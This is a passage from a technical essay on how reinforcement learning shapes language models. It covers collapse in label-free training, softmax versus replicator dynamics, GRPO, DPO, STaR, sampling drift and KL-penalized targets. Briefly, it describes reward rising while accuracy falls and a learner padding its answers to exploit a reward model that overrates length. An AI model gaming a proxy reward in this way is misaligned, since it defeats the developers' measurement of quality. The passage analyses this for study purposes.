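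In October 2026, Ding analyzed label-free training on many problems at once. Such training often helps at first, but later the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, sometimes until the model gives the same answer to every problem. A study by He and colleagues, which Ding cites, found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently found this kind of failure with 512 or more. A theory of one problem at a time cannot explain why the number of problems matters.

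In Ding's model, the logit of problem i is z_i = u_i + λv. u_i affects only that problem, while v is shared and stands for anything that pushes all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives a push from every problem. These pushes cancel if half the problems lean towards each answer, but sampling creates small imbalances, and a small common shift grows as long as enough problems are undecided. For three samples, a problem counts as undecided while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the common shift has more time to grow and may eventually flip every problem in the minority.

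The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F(a) is the update at the model's initial confidence a, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F. Doubling the shared coupling λ thus cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and models that initially gave their preferred answer 62% of the time, collapse set in at about 536 problems. The majority answer was initially correct on 80% of the problems. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Near the critical number, identical settings sometimes led to collapse and sometimes did not, depending only on which answers the model happened to sample.

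Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to cancel any common push never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The numerical predictions, based on measurements of the network before training, were correct in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the explanation for them remains a hypothesis.

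The collapse can happen even when the objective is fixed. In the two-answer model, average self-agreement is a fixed function of the parameters, and it approaches its maximum both in runs that collapse and in runs that keep their accuracy. The initial model and the sampling noise therefore determine which outcome occurs.

Self-play, in which a learner plays against copies of itself, also gives each θ a fixed score, but the score can be useless. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy has an expected payoff of zero against an exact copy of itself. The learner improves by treating the current copy as a fixed opponent. If the copy favours rock, the update favours paper, and later updates can favour scissors and then rock again. The stable policy, in the performative sense, plays each move a third of the time, because no policy can do better against it. Some developers also keep earlier versions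 as opponents. The same θ can then score high in one run and low in another, depending on which versions each run has stored, so its quality does depend on earlier choices.

The same happens when the other players learn too. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study a population of REINFORCE learners who play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player receives b if both cooperate and c if both defect, while a lone defector gets b + c and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting thus always earns c more in the current round. But a pair stays together only if both cooperate, and otherwise the learner draws a new partner, so cooperating can pay off later. Over two rounds, the total gain from cooperating rather than defecting is

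b · Var − 2c,

where Var is the variance of the cooperation rates in the population. Take b = 20 and c = 1. If half the population cooperates 10% of the time and the other half 90%, the variance is 0.16 and cooperating gains 1.2. If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperating loses 2, although the average cooperation rate is the same. A learner with an unchanged policy can therefore find that more cooperation pays at one time and costs reward at another. Russell and colleagues prove that a population with enough initial variance shifts towards cooperation but stops short of full cooperation. Their learners do not discount rewards, so the missing outer factor plays no part here.

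Treating the parameters of the whole population as one candidate makes the scores fixed again. But each candidate then has one score per learner, and a change that raises one learner's score may lower another's, so the population as a whole is not increasing any single quantity.

Retrained reward models are a harder case to classify. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would judge a response. As training changes the learner's responses, the reward model may become unreliable on them, so developers sometimes collect new judgements and retrain it. Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers. The learner starts to pad its answers, people mark the padding down, and the retrained reward model gives such answers less reward. A policy that pads its answers had a high score before the retraining and has a low one afterwards. The new reward model also depends on what the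 learner wrote earlier, so two runs could reach the same θ and give it different scores. (A KL penalty changes the score in a similar way if the developer replaces the reference model during training.)

If quality means the reward that the current network gives, this does not fit Demski's model case of selection. But quality could instead mean the human judgement that the network is trained to predict. By that definition, the padded answers were never good, and retraining only corrected a measurement error, which Demski's account of selection allows. This argument holds only if people's judgements stay the same. If reading thousands of the model's answers changes what the judges like, the learner's earlier behaviour has changed the standard.

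## Why does reinforcement depend on what the model already does?

Training strengthens a behaviour partly in proportion to how common it already is, so two behaviours that earn the same reward can get very different amounts of reinforcement. The candidates here are single behaviours, each with a fixed reward, so the objective J(θ) is fixed too. The result of a training run can still depend heavily on the starting model and on which behaviours happened to be sampled.

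### How a behaviour's share grows

In the simplest case, a policy has a short list of behaviours and a separate adjustable number for each, its logit z_a. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Raising z_a slightly raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of expected reward:

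∂J/∂z_a = π(a) · (r(a) − J) = π(a) · A(a),

where A(a) is the advantage. Plain gradient ascent therefore changes each logit at a rate equal to probability times advantage.

The natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a). Plain gradient ascent looks for the direction in which J rises fastest for a given change in the parameters, whereas the natural gradient does so for a given change in the policy's output, measured by KL divergence. Changing the logit of a rare behaviour hardly affects the output, so the natural gradient moves that logit further. Each logit then changes at the rate A(a), and the probabilities follow

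dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · A(a).

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare it with the equation for the plain gradient, which has extra factors of probability:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [π(a)A(a) − Σ_b π(b)²A(b)].

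Under the replicator equation, training is literally selection among behaviours. The list of behaviours is fixed, each behaviour a has a fixed fitness equal to its reward r(a), and a behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero. After time t, each behaviour's share is proportional to its starting share times exp(r(a) · t). A behaviour that starts with a nonzero share, however small, therefore eventually overtakes any behaviour with a lower reward.

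The plain gradient gives common behaviours an additional advantage. Suppose one correct behaviour has a probability of 20%, another one in a million, and thousands of wrong behaviours share the rest. The expected reward is then 0.2.

| | Common correct | Rare correct | Typical wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Change in logit, plain gradient | 0.16 | 0.0000008 | almost 0 |
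| Relative change in probability, plain gradient | +12.8% | −3.2% | −3.2% |
| Relative change in probability, natural gradient | +80% | +80% | −20% |

The changes are rates per unit of training time, which is the number of steps times the step size. Under the plain gradient, the rare correct behaviour loses share as fast as the wrong ones, because its logit hardly moves while that of the common behaviour rises, and the probabilities must sum to 1. If a single wrong behaviour made up the remaining 80%, the rare correct one would gain 9.6% instead, because the wrong behaviour's share would shrink.

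GRPO lies between the plain gradient and the replicator equation. In *Rate or Fate*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) consider a choice between correct and wrong responses. They find that the share q of correct responses grows at a rate proportional to (q(1 − q))^1.5 if the groups are large and the checker makes no mistakes. The exponent is 2 for the plain gradient and 1 for the replicator equation. In the earlier example with two actions and one parameter, a good action that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 50% after about 14 units of training time under the replicator equation, 2,000 under GRPO and a million under the plain gradient.

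Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, and tested the comparison by training a three-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs with a deliberately unreliable checker. Accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones and fell when the reverse was true, as their equation predicts. This confirms the direction of the growth but not the exact power.

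### A behaviour that appears once in a million responses

The growth equations describe a learner that knows the reward of every behaviour at all times. An on-policy learner only finds out the rewards of the behaviours it samples. If a model solves a problem in a particular way once in a million responses, a group of 16 rollouts contains that solution with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^16 ≈ 0.000016,

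or about one group in 62,500. The model would have to answer the problem about 693,000 times to have an even chance of producing the solution once. If training comes back to the problem ten times, the chance is about 1 in 6,250.

The factor π(a) in the plain gradient comes from this rarity. When the rare solution does appear, the update reinforces it strongly. If the other 15 responses are wrong, its normalized reward under GRPO is +3.87. But the solution almost never appears, so the average update is tiny. To follow the replicator equation with samples, a learner would have to divide each update by the behaviour's probability, which here means multiplying it by a million. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this correction cancels in the plain update but not in the replicator version, whose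 updates are therefore noisier. For rare behaviours, the replicator equation then describes an average over many runs, where nearly all runs never sample the behaviour and a few make an enormous update.

In *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022) extend the comparison with evolution to this noise. For small learning rates, they derive three effects of the sampled natural gradient and match them to selection, mutation and random genetic drift in a standard equation of population genetics. Their mutation term only pushes the policy away from always choosing one behaviour and does not create new ones. The derivation also assumes small updates, so it fails for very rare behaviours, where a single update can be huge.

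If a group does not contain a particular behaviour, GRPO leaves that behaviour's logit exactly as it was, at least when every behaviour has its own logit, because the normalized rewards in a group sum to zero. Its probability can still change. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and all use pairing, which has a probability of 25%. If the other 12 all make the same mistake, which has a probability of almost 75%, the mistake loses more than pairing takes up, and with a step size of 0.1 the behaviours that did not appear gain about 2%. If the 12 responses make 12 different rare mistakes, the unseen behaviours lose about 1%. Their own rewards make no difference in either case. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) concentrates on the loss, which widens the gap between common and rare correct solutions. (What happens among equally rewarded behaviours in the long run is a separate question.)

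GRPO makes no update when all responses in a group have the same reward. With a success rate q and n responses per group, the probability of this is q^n + (1 − q)^n. For groups of eight, it is 17% when the success rate is 20%, and 92% when the success rate is 1%. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore treats success rates between 20% and 80% as the range in which GRPO reliably gets a signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces groups whose rewards are all the same with new ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates this with 6,000 problems, each with its own parameter and a starting success rate taken from real data. In the simulation, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. If only one response in a million is correct, even DAPO would need about 62,500 groups of 16 to find one it could use.

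The bias against rare behaviours also appears in trained language models. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranks correct responses to each of 800 training problems by their probability under the initial model, then checks whether GRPO made them more likely. GRPO more often raised the probability of responses that were already more probable, and almost never raised that of the rarest ones. All of these responses had been sampled during training, so a failure to sample rare responses cannot fully explain the bias.

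How much probability the rare responses lose depends on the update rule. *F-GRPO* (2026) tests a variant of GRPO intended to preserve rare correct solutions. For each of 97 problems with at least 100 different correct responses, the paper measures the total probability of the five that were least likely under the base model. With groups of eight responses, this total was higher after training with the variant than after ordinary GRPO on 89 of the 97 problems.

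### What changes in a neural network

Language models do not have a separate logit for each response, so an update to one response also changes others. If the model samples y with advantage A and makes a small update with step size η, the log probability of another response y′ changes by approximately

η · A · (∇ log π(y) · ∇ log π(y′)).

The product in brackets is large and positive if the same parameter changes make both responses more likely. Reinforcing pairing on one sum can therefore make pairing more likely on another, even if the model has not yet tried it there.

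A rare response may also consist of fairly common steps. Suppose a solution needs three unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, so the full solution has a probability of one in a million. If the first choice alone improves the reward, training may raise its probability to 50%. The full solution is then 50 times as likely, and about one in 1,250 groups of 16 responses contains it. If the three choices only help together, the reward doesn't favor any of them until the model samples the full solution. Finding out how often real abilities build up this way takes experiments on what training adds to the base model.

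Shared parameters can also do harm. Work cited by *ANCORA* (2026) found that making the wrong answers in a group less likely can also lower the probability of a correct answer the model never sampled, an effect called lazy likelihood displacement. *ANCORA* attributes this to the small number of samples, because training suppresses the few wrong answers that were sampled instead of moving away from wrong answers in general.

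In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) set up an experiment in which training selects a whole pattern of behaviour at once. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B, as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model began its answers as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label.

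They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the names. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Training on questions labelled B selected Bob instead.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified version in which the characters never change and training only adjusts how often each one appears. Each character's logit then changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, and every character with less than the highest reward disappears. In the experiment, the candidates were characters that fine-tuning had introduced, and the reward on A determined how the model behaved on B. The set-up is artificial, since the developers tied refusal on one label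 to good performance on the other. But the experiment shows that training can worsen behaviour on prompts for which the model never sampled a response.

### Flat regions, local optima and missing samples

A run can depend on its starting point for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

J may be nearly flat where the run starts, so that even the exact gradient is tiny. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and two almost identical starting policies that mostly choose the worst action:

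- From 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 steps.
- From 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moves towards the second-best action and then takes over 7,000 steps to leave it.

From the unlucky start, the second-best action's logit initially rises about four times as fast as the best action's, because the second-best action is five times as likely to be chosen and has nearly the same advantage. Once the policy almost always chooses the second-best action, the best action's logit rises slowly, because its small advantage is multiplied by a small probability. The natural gradient with exact rewards avoids this slowdown. With the same start and step size, it would make the best action as likely as the second-best after about 40 steps.

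Mei and colleagues prove that if the policy is trained with the exact gradient and every action has its own logit, it converges to the best action from any starting point. After t steps, the remaining gap in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during the run. This bound is 10,000 times as large when c is 0.001 as when c is 0.1. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, makes convergence much faster but slightly shifts the optimum.

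Even with the exact gradient, gradient ascent cannot leave a local optimum, because every small change in the parameters lowers J. Local optima can arise when behaviours share parameters. For example, three behaviours might have rewards 0.8, 0 and 1, with a single parameter θ that sets their logits to −θ, 0 and θ. From any start below about −0.33, gradient ascent moves towards the behaviour with reward 0.8. At θ = −1, the policy chooses the best behaviour 9% of the time, so the learner has plenty of samples of it. But raising θ also makes the middle behaviour, which has reward 0, more common, and at first the net effect is to lower J. The natural gradient would not help, because with one parameter it points the same way as the plain gradient. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves that the number of local maxima for a softmax policy with shared parameters can grow exponentially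 with the number of actions, even with a single situation and deterministic rewards. The proof concerns training on recorded data, so on-policy sampling is not the cause of these maxima.

The remaining reason is that the learner may never sample a better behaviour, so its updates do not reflect J's slope towards that behaviour, even when the slope is clear. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that missing samples can affect which behaviour the learner ends up with. They varied the baseline, a number that the learner subtracts from every reward without changing the average update. People had mostly used baselines to make the updates less noisy.

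In Chung and colleagues' simplest example, the good action has reward 1, the bad one has reward 0, and the baseline is −1. The bad action then counts as 0 − (−1) = +1, so it becomes more likely each time the learner samples it. Chung and colleagues prove that under the natural gradient, the learner has a positive probability of choosing the bad action forever. With three increasing step sizes, the learner ended at the bad action in 5, 14 and 22 of 100 runs, respectively. Under the plain gradient, the policy converges to the good action but may stay near the bad one for a very long time.

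To separate this effect from noise, they compared baselines that give the same variance. In a problem with three actions and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they raised or lowered the minimum-variance baseline by 0.5. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, but some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the minimum-variance baseline itself, settled on the action with reward 0.7. A low baseline reinforces most of what the policy samples, so the policy commits early to the actions it samples first, whereas a high baseline pushes it towards actions it has not just sampled. The runs ended at different policies even though they maximized the same J from the same start, with the same average update at every policy.

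The average reward of the current policy is a common baseline, and GRPO subtracts an estimate of it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline lets the sampled natural gradient converge to the best policy. The variance remains unbounded with or without the baseline, so reduced variance cannot explain the benefit. The paper attributes it to less aggressive updates.

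A policy can also stop producing samples that it used to produce. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained small networks to bid in a series of auctions against an opponent who always bids 5. A learner pays its own bid when it wins, so the best bid is just above 5, and it gets zero reward if it loses every auction. The networks started with bids around 10 and could improve by bidding less, but this took them close to 5, where one update that is slightly too large moves most bids below 5. If bids then have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, fewer than one batch in 100 contains a winning bid, and a batch without one produces an update of exactly zero when nothing is subtracted from the rewards.

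At the lowest of three learning rates, all three REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then collapsed to almost no reward, both with and without a baseline. Actor-critic methods, which use a second network to estimate future rewards, could learn for longer before they collapsed. Limiting the size of each update kept every REINFORCE run at a high reward, but some actor-critic runs still failed. Near the collapse of one actor-critic run, the second network estimated higher rewards for losing bids than for winning ones, so the policy was trained on a wrong signal in addition to lacking a good one. The evidence comes from one simple environment with three runs per setting, but it shows that a policy can move away from high-reward behavior and then receive almost no information about how to return to it.

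More rollouts or a better choice of what to sample can help with missing samples, but not with a local optimum. Chung and colleagues identify on-policy sampling as a root cause, since a bad update worsens the policy, which then collects worse data for the next update. They conclude that treating reinforcement learning as ordinary optimization of J(θ) may not be enough. Their remedy lets a separate policy choose the actions and reweights the results to keep the average update correct. If this policy keeps trying every action often enough, the natural gradient converges to the best action with any bounded baseline. This is easy to arrange with three actions, but no sampling policy can give a useful probability to every possible response of a language model.

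## What decides between equally rewarded behaviours?

When two behaviours earn the same reward, expected reward doesn't favour either, yet training often ends up strongly favouring one. Suppose a model has two correct responses to the sum, pairing (probability 0.30) and adding one by one (0.10), and gives wrong responses with probability 0.60. Expected reward is 0.4, so both correct responses have an advantage of 0.6. The candidates here are output distributions. Any distribution that mixes only the two correct responses has an expected reward of 1, whatever the proportions, so a continuous range of candidates all maximise expected reward.

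Under the replicator equation, both correct responses grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 3:1. Training ends with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which is the starting distribution with the wrong responses removed.

Under plain gradient ascent on softmax logits, the logit of pairing rises at 0.18 per unit of time and that of adding one by one at 0.06. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities therefore starts to grow at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 per unit of time. As pairing pulls ahead, the gap between the two probabilities widens, which helps pairing further. The two rules maximize the same expected reward from the same start but lead to different distributions.

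### STaR, GRPO and DPO

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, work out how this log ratio changes under STaR, DPO and GRPO. They write each method as a replicator equation, with a method-specific score in place of fitness. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In the table, A is pairing, B is adding one by one, and ρ is the total probability of correct responses.

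| Method | Score of A minus score of B | Value in the example | Outcome without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | (p_A − p_B) / ρ | +0.5 | The commoner response takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | The ratio stays at 3:1 |
| DPO | g(log p_A) − g(log p_B), with g a decreasing function | −0.14 | The two become equally likely |

(The DPO value assumes that the two constants in g are 1 and 0. The step sizes differ between methods, so only the signs are comparable.)

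The STaR result depends on Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's score, which already includes each response's frequency. A flexible model that fitted the filtered samples perfectly would reproduce their 3:1 ratio. Davis and Recht analyse rejection sampling, which is nearly the same procedure, and find that the average update equals the gradient of log p. The natural gradient of log p also preserves the ratio. So filtering for correct solutions does not by itself make one correct solution dominate.

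Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's result for GRPO conflicts with that of Rad and colleagues, who find that the correct response with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. Both papers start from the same advantages. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that the policy follows the replicator equation, while Rad and colleagues derive its movement from softmax logits, which gives common responses extra growth. By Rad and colleagues' equations, a correct response's share of the total correct probability grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares of all correct responses. Here the sum is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the share for pairing (0.75) grows and the share for adding one by one (0.25) shrinks. The probabilities of wrong responses even out, because the most common ones lose probability fastest.

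Neither account fits language models exactly, because they have no separate logit for each response. But *Rewarding the Unlikely* found that GRPO mostly strengthened correct responses that were already probable, which fits the softmax account better.

DPO equalizes the probabilities of individual correct responses rather than of the ideas behind them. If pairing could be worded in ten ways and adding one by one in only one, pairing would get ten elevenths of the total probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore count equalization as a loss of structure, even though every correct response keeps some probability.

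### Genetic drift

Both papers compare the noise from sampling to genetic drift, which population geneticists often describe with the Wright–Fisher model. In this model, a population has a fixed size, and each generation consists of random draws from the one before. Even if two variants of a gene are equally good, their shares fluctuate by chance until one variant disappears and the other reaches fixation, meaning every member has it. In training, the batch of sampled responses corresponds to a generation.

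In the example, about 43% of groups of eight responses contain no adding one by one, and in about 11% adding one by one comes up more often than pairing. If the learner divides each update by the response's probability, as the replicator equation requires, a group with three pairings and one adding one by one pushes both logits equally, because 3/0.30 = 1/0.10. A group with two pairings and no adding one by one raises the ratio of pairing to adding one by one, and a group with the reverse lowers it.

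For small updates these effects cancel on average, but nothing pulls the ratio back to 3:1 after chance moves it away. The ratio keeps drifting until one response has almost vanished, and the learner then rarely samples that response. The average share of pairing over many runs stays at its starting value of 0.75, so if every run ends with only one response left, that response must be pairing in three quarters of the runs and adding one by one in the rest.

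Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive an equation in which, when nearly all responses are correct, this noise adds variance of y(1 − y)/B per unit of time, where y is the share of pairing and B is the batch size. The average of y(1 − y), which measures how mixed the policy is, therefore halves every 0.69 · B units of time. Larger batches delay fixation but do not prevent it.

They conclude that noise matters most for GRPO, where it drives the policy to one correct response or a few. Noise has little effect on STaR, which collapses anyway, and it can leave some responses dominant under DPO despite that method's tendency to equalize them. A very small entropy bonus prevents any response from disappearing completely, but the policy still spends most of its time close to distributions with little variety.

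Their noise term does not shrink as the model masters a problem. In GRPO, the noise largely does shrink, because groups without a wrong response produce no update. Drift on a single problem may therefore stop well before fixation. It can continue longer if the model keeps making mistakes, or if training on other problems also moves the shared parameters.

With softmax logits, an even split between two correct responses is unstable, because the gradient amplifies any small imbalance. Sampling noise therefore determines which response gets ahead.

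### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They argue that maximizing expected reward inevitably concentrates a softmax policy on a few outcomes, even with perfect exploration and no noise. An outcome is the end result of a rollout, whichever route led there. They give each outcome its own logit and derive

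d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j,

which is where the rate of 0.12 in the example comes from. From this they argue that the ratio grows exponentially.

That step doesn't account for changes in the advantage. With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct response has an advantage equal to the total probability of wrong responses, which falls towards zero during training. The table shows the example trained with exact gradients. The last two columns apply to both the plain gradient and GRPO with softmax logits and large groups, which pass through the same distributions at different speeds.

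| Accuracy | Ratio under the replicator equation | Ratio with a single wrong response | Ratio with thousands of rare wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3:1 | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| 90% | 3:1 | 8:1 | 36:1 |
| 99% | 3:1 | 24:1 | 396:1 |
| 99.9% | 3:1 | 74:1 | about 4,000:1 |

With a single wrong response, the plain gradient takes about 60 units of time to reach 99% accuracy. If the log ratio had kept growing at its initial rate of 0.12, the ratio would by then be over 3,000:1 instead of 24:1. At 90% accuracy, adding one by one still has a probability of about 10%, as it did at the start, so all the probability that pairing has gained came from the wrong response.

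Many rare wrong responses make the collapse much worse. Accuracy then rises more slowly, so the advantage stays large for longer and the more common response has more time to pull ahead. Even so, the ratio eventually grows only as a power of time. Under the plain gradient, it grows like √t with one wrong response and like t with thousands. Under GRPO, it grows like t with one and like t² with thousands. The ratio has no upper limit, so Sinha and colleagues are right about the long-run outcome of the softmax gradient, but a real run may stop long before then.

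Sinha and colleagues also say that the collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm, but the replicator equation is a counterexample. It increases the same expected reward and keeps the ratio at 3:1 forever. Their own abstract describes the log ratio as changing in proportion to the difference in reward, which is the replicator's rule and leaves the ratio between equally rewarded outcomes unchanged. Expected reward permits collapse because it is the same for all the tied distributions, but the learner moves towards one response because of how it updates its logits.

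Nor does the claim survive a KL penalty inside the objective. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected reward, but subtracting a penalty from expected reward makes a new objective. When two responses have equal rewards, the penalized objective is highest if their ratio is the same as in the base model. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give a general equation for the log ratio which, for this case, reduces to

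d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = β · [log 3 − log(p_A / p_B)].

With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, half of any deviation from 3:1 disappears in about 17 units of time. A smaller β slows the return without changing its destination. The plain gradient has the same destination but returns more slowly when one of the responses has become rare. (If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β can itself cause collapse, because the optimum is then lopsided.)

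To restore the proportions among correct responses, the penalty has to cover individual responses. Rad and colleagues mainly study a penalty that acts only on the split between correct and wrong responses, so it does not restore those proportions.

An entropy bonus, by contrast, pulls equally rewarded responses towards equal probabilities, but it also raises the probability of wrong responses. If ε is the weight of the bonus and there is no KL penalty, each wrong response ends up with e^(−1/ε) times the probability of each correct one. For ε = 0.1 this factor is only 0.000045, but a million wrong responses would together have 45 times the probability of one correct response. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore propose an additional penalty on correct responses that resemble each other, which requires a good measure of similarity between solutions.

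### Dividing reward by frequency

The correction that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the current probability of that outcome. The learner treats this probability as a constant when it computes the gradient. Each logit then changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i · Σ_k r_k.

In the example, this is 0.4 for pairing and 0.8 for adding one by one, so their log ratio shrinks at 0.4 per unit of time. Training ends with each at 0.5.

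In general, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. The update is the gradient of Σ r_i · log p_i, which supervised learning would maximize on a dataset containing each outcome in proportion to its reward. Only one output distribution maximizes this function, so the starting proportions no longer affect the result. The drawback is a lower expected reward when rewards differ. With two outcomes worth 1 and 0.5, the policy chooses the worse one a third of the time and averages 0.83.

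A language model's probability of reaching an outcome is hard to compute, so the practical version, IPS-GRPO, uses the outcome's frequency in the group, with a lower limit to avoid extreme values. Suppose a group of eight has three responses that use pairing, one that adds one by one, and four that are wrong. Each pairing response gets a reward of 2.67 and the one that adds one by one gets 8, so both approaches receive 8 in total. In the 43% of groups where no response adds one by one, the correction cannot help that approach.

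Someone also has to decide what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the final answer, both approaches reach the same one, 210, and the correction does not distinguish between them.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid on which a policy can reach two end points, A and B, with equal rewards. There are 35 routes to A and 7 to B. The policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training but ended up going to A almost every time. The policy trained using IPS-GRPO kept reaching both with comparable frequency, although it still settled on a few routes to each.

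Their explanation for the collapse, that A contributes more to the gradient because it is more frequent, is incomplete. If all 42 routes started equally likely and each had its own logit, the exact gradient would strengthen them equally, and A would stay five times as common as B. An entropy bonus computed over whole routes would also be largest at 5:1. Something else must push the policy further towards A, perhaps the decisions that many routes share, sampling noise, or both.

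They also trained a four-billion-parameter language model on three sets of puzzles, where each puzzle had several valid solutions. They then measured coverage, the fraction of the valid solutions that the trained model produced over many samples. With IPS-GRPO instead of GRPO, coverage rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional block structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical formulas. All the runs used a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, so in practice such a penalty did not ensure broad coverage. But the comparison leaves out the pretrained model, which may already have had low coverage.

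The gain also depended on group size. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO covered only 18% of the solutions with four responses per group, little more than ordinary GRPO, and it did best with 16 responses.

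## Does a KL penalty give training a fixed target?

If the reward rule, the base model and β stay the same, they determine a single best output distribution before the learner samples its first response. The candidates here are output distributions for one problem. With a KL penalty, the score of a distribution π is

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π_base(y)).

Three steps lead to the best π, as Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*:

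1. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into −β · Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / [π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)]).
2. The terms in square brackets add up to Z = Σ_y π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is usually not 1. Dividing them by Z gives a probability distribution, the tilted distribution p_β(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. With p_β in place of the brackets, the score becomes J_β(π) = β · [log Z − D(π ‖ p_β)].

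Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals p_β, so the tilted distribution p_β is the unique optimum. Every other distribution scores lower by β times its divergence from p_β. If the network cannot represent p_β, the best distribution it can represent is the one with the smallest divergence from p_β.

The base model gives pairing with probability 0.30, adding one by one with probability 0.10, and wrong responses with probability 0.60. With β = 0.5, the target multiplies the weight of each correct response by e² ≈ 7.4. Dividing by Z then gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. This target scores 0.63, and the base model scores 0.40. A model that gives only correct responses, still in the ratio 3:1, scores 0.54, which is less than the target because the extra penalty outweighs the extra reward.

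The learner's responses change after every update during training, but p_β stays fixed. SFT also has a fixed target, the distribution of the stored examples. It minimizes the divergence of the data from the model, averaged over the stored examples, whereas KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes D(π ‖ p_β), averaged over the learner's own responses. Nobody can write out the full tilted distribution of a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But the ratio of any two responses' target probabilities is easy to compute, because Z cancels.

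### The base model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior.

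They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximizing reward alone makes a language model repetitive and less fluent, while some methods that match a target distribution work well without maximizing expected reward, so they credit the matching for the success. But KL-penalized reward and closeness to the target rank all distributions in the same order, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either description.

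One can also sample from the tilted distribution without training. In the example, this means drawing responses from the base model, keeping every correct one, and keeping each wrong one with probability e^(−2), or about 14%. Of the remaining responses, 83% are correct, exactly as under p_β. This procedure is plainly selection among single behaviours, since it draws candidates from a fixed source, scores them and mostly keeps the better ones. A KL-penalized run that reaches its target produces the same responses with the same probabilities.

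### How DPO trains offline

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(p_β(y) / π_base(y)) + β · log Z,

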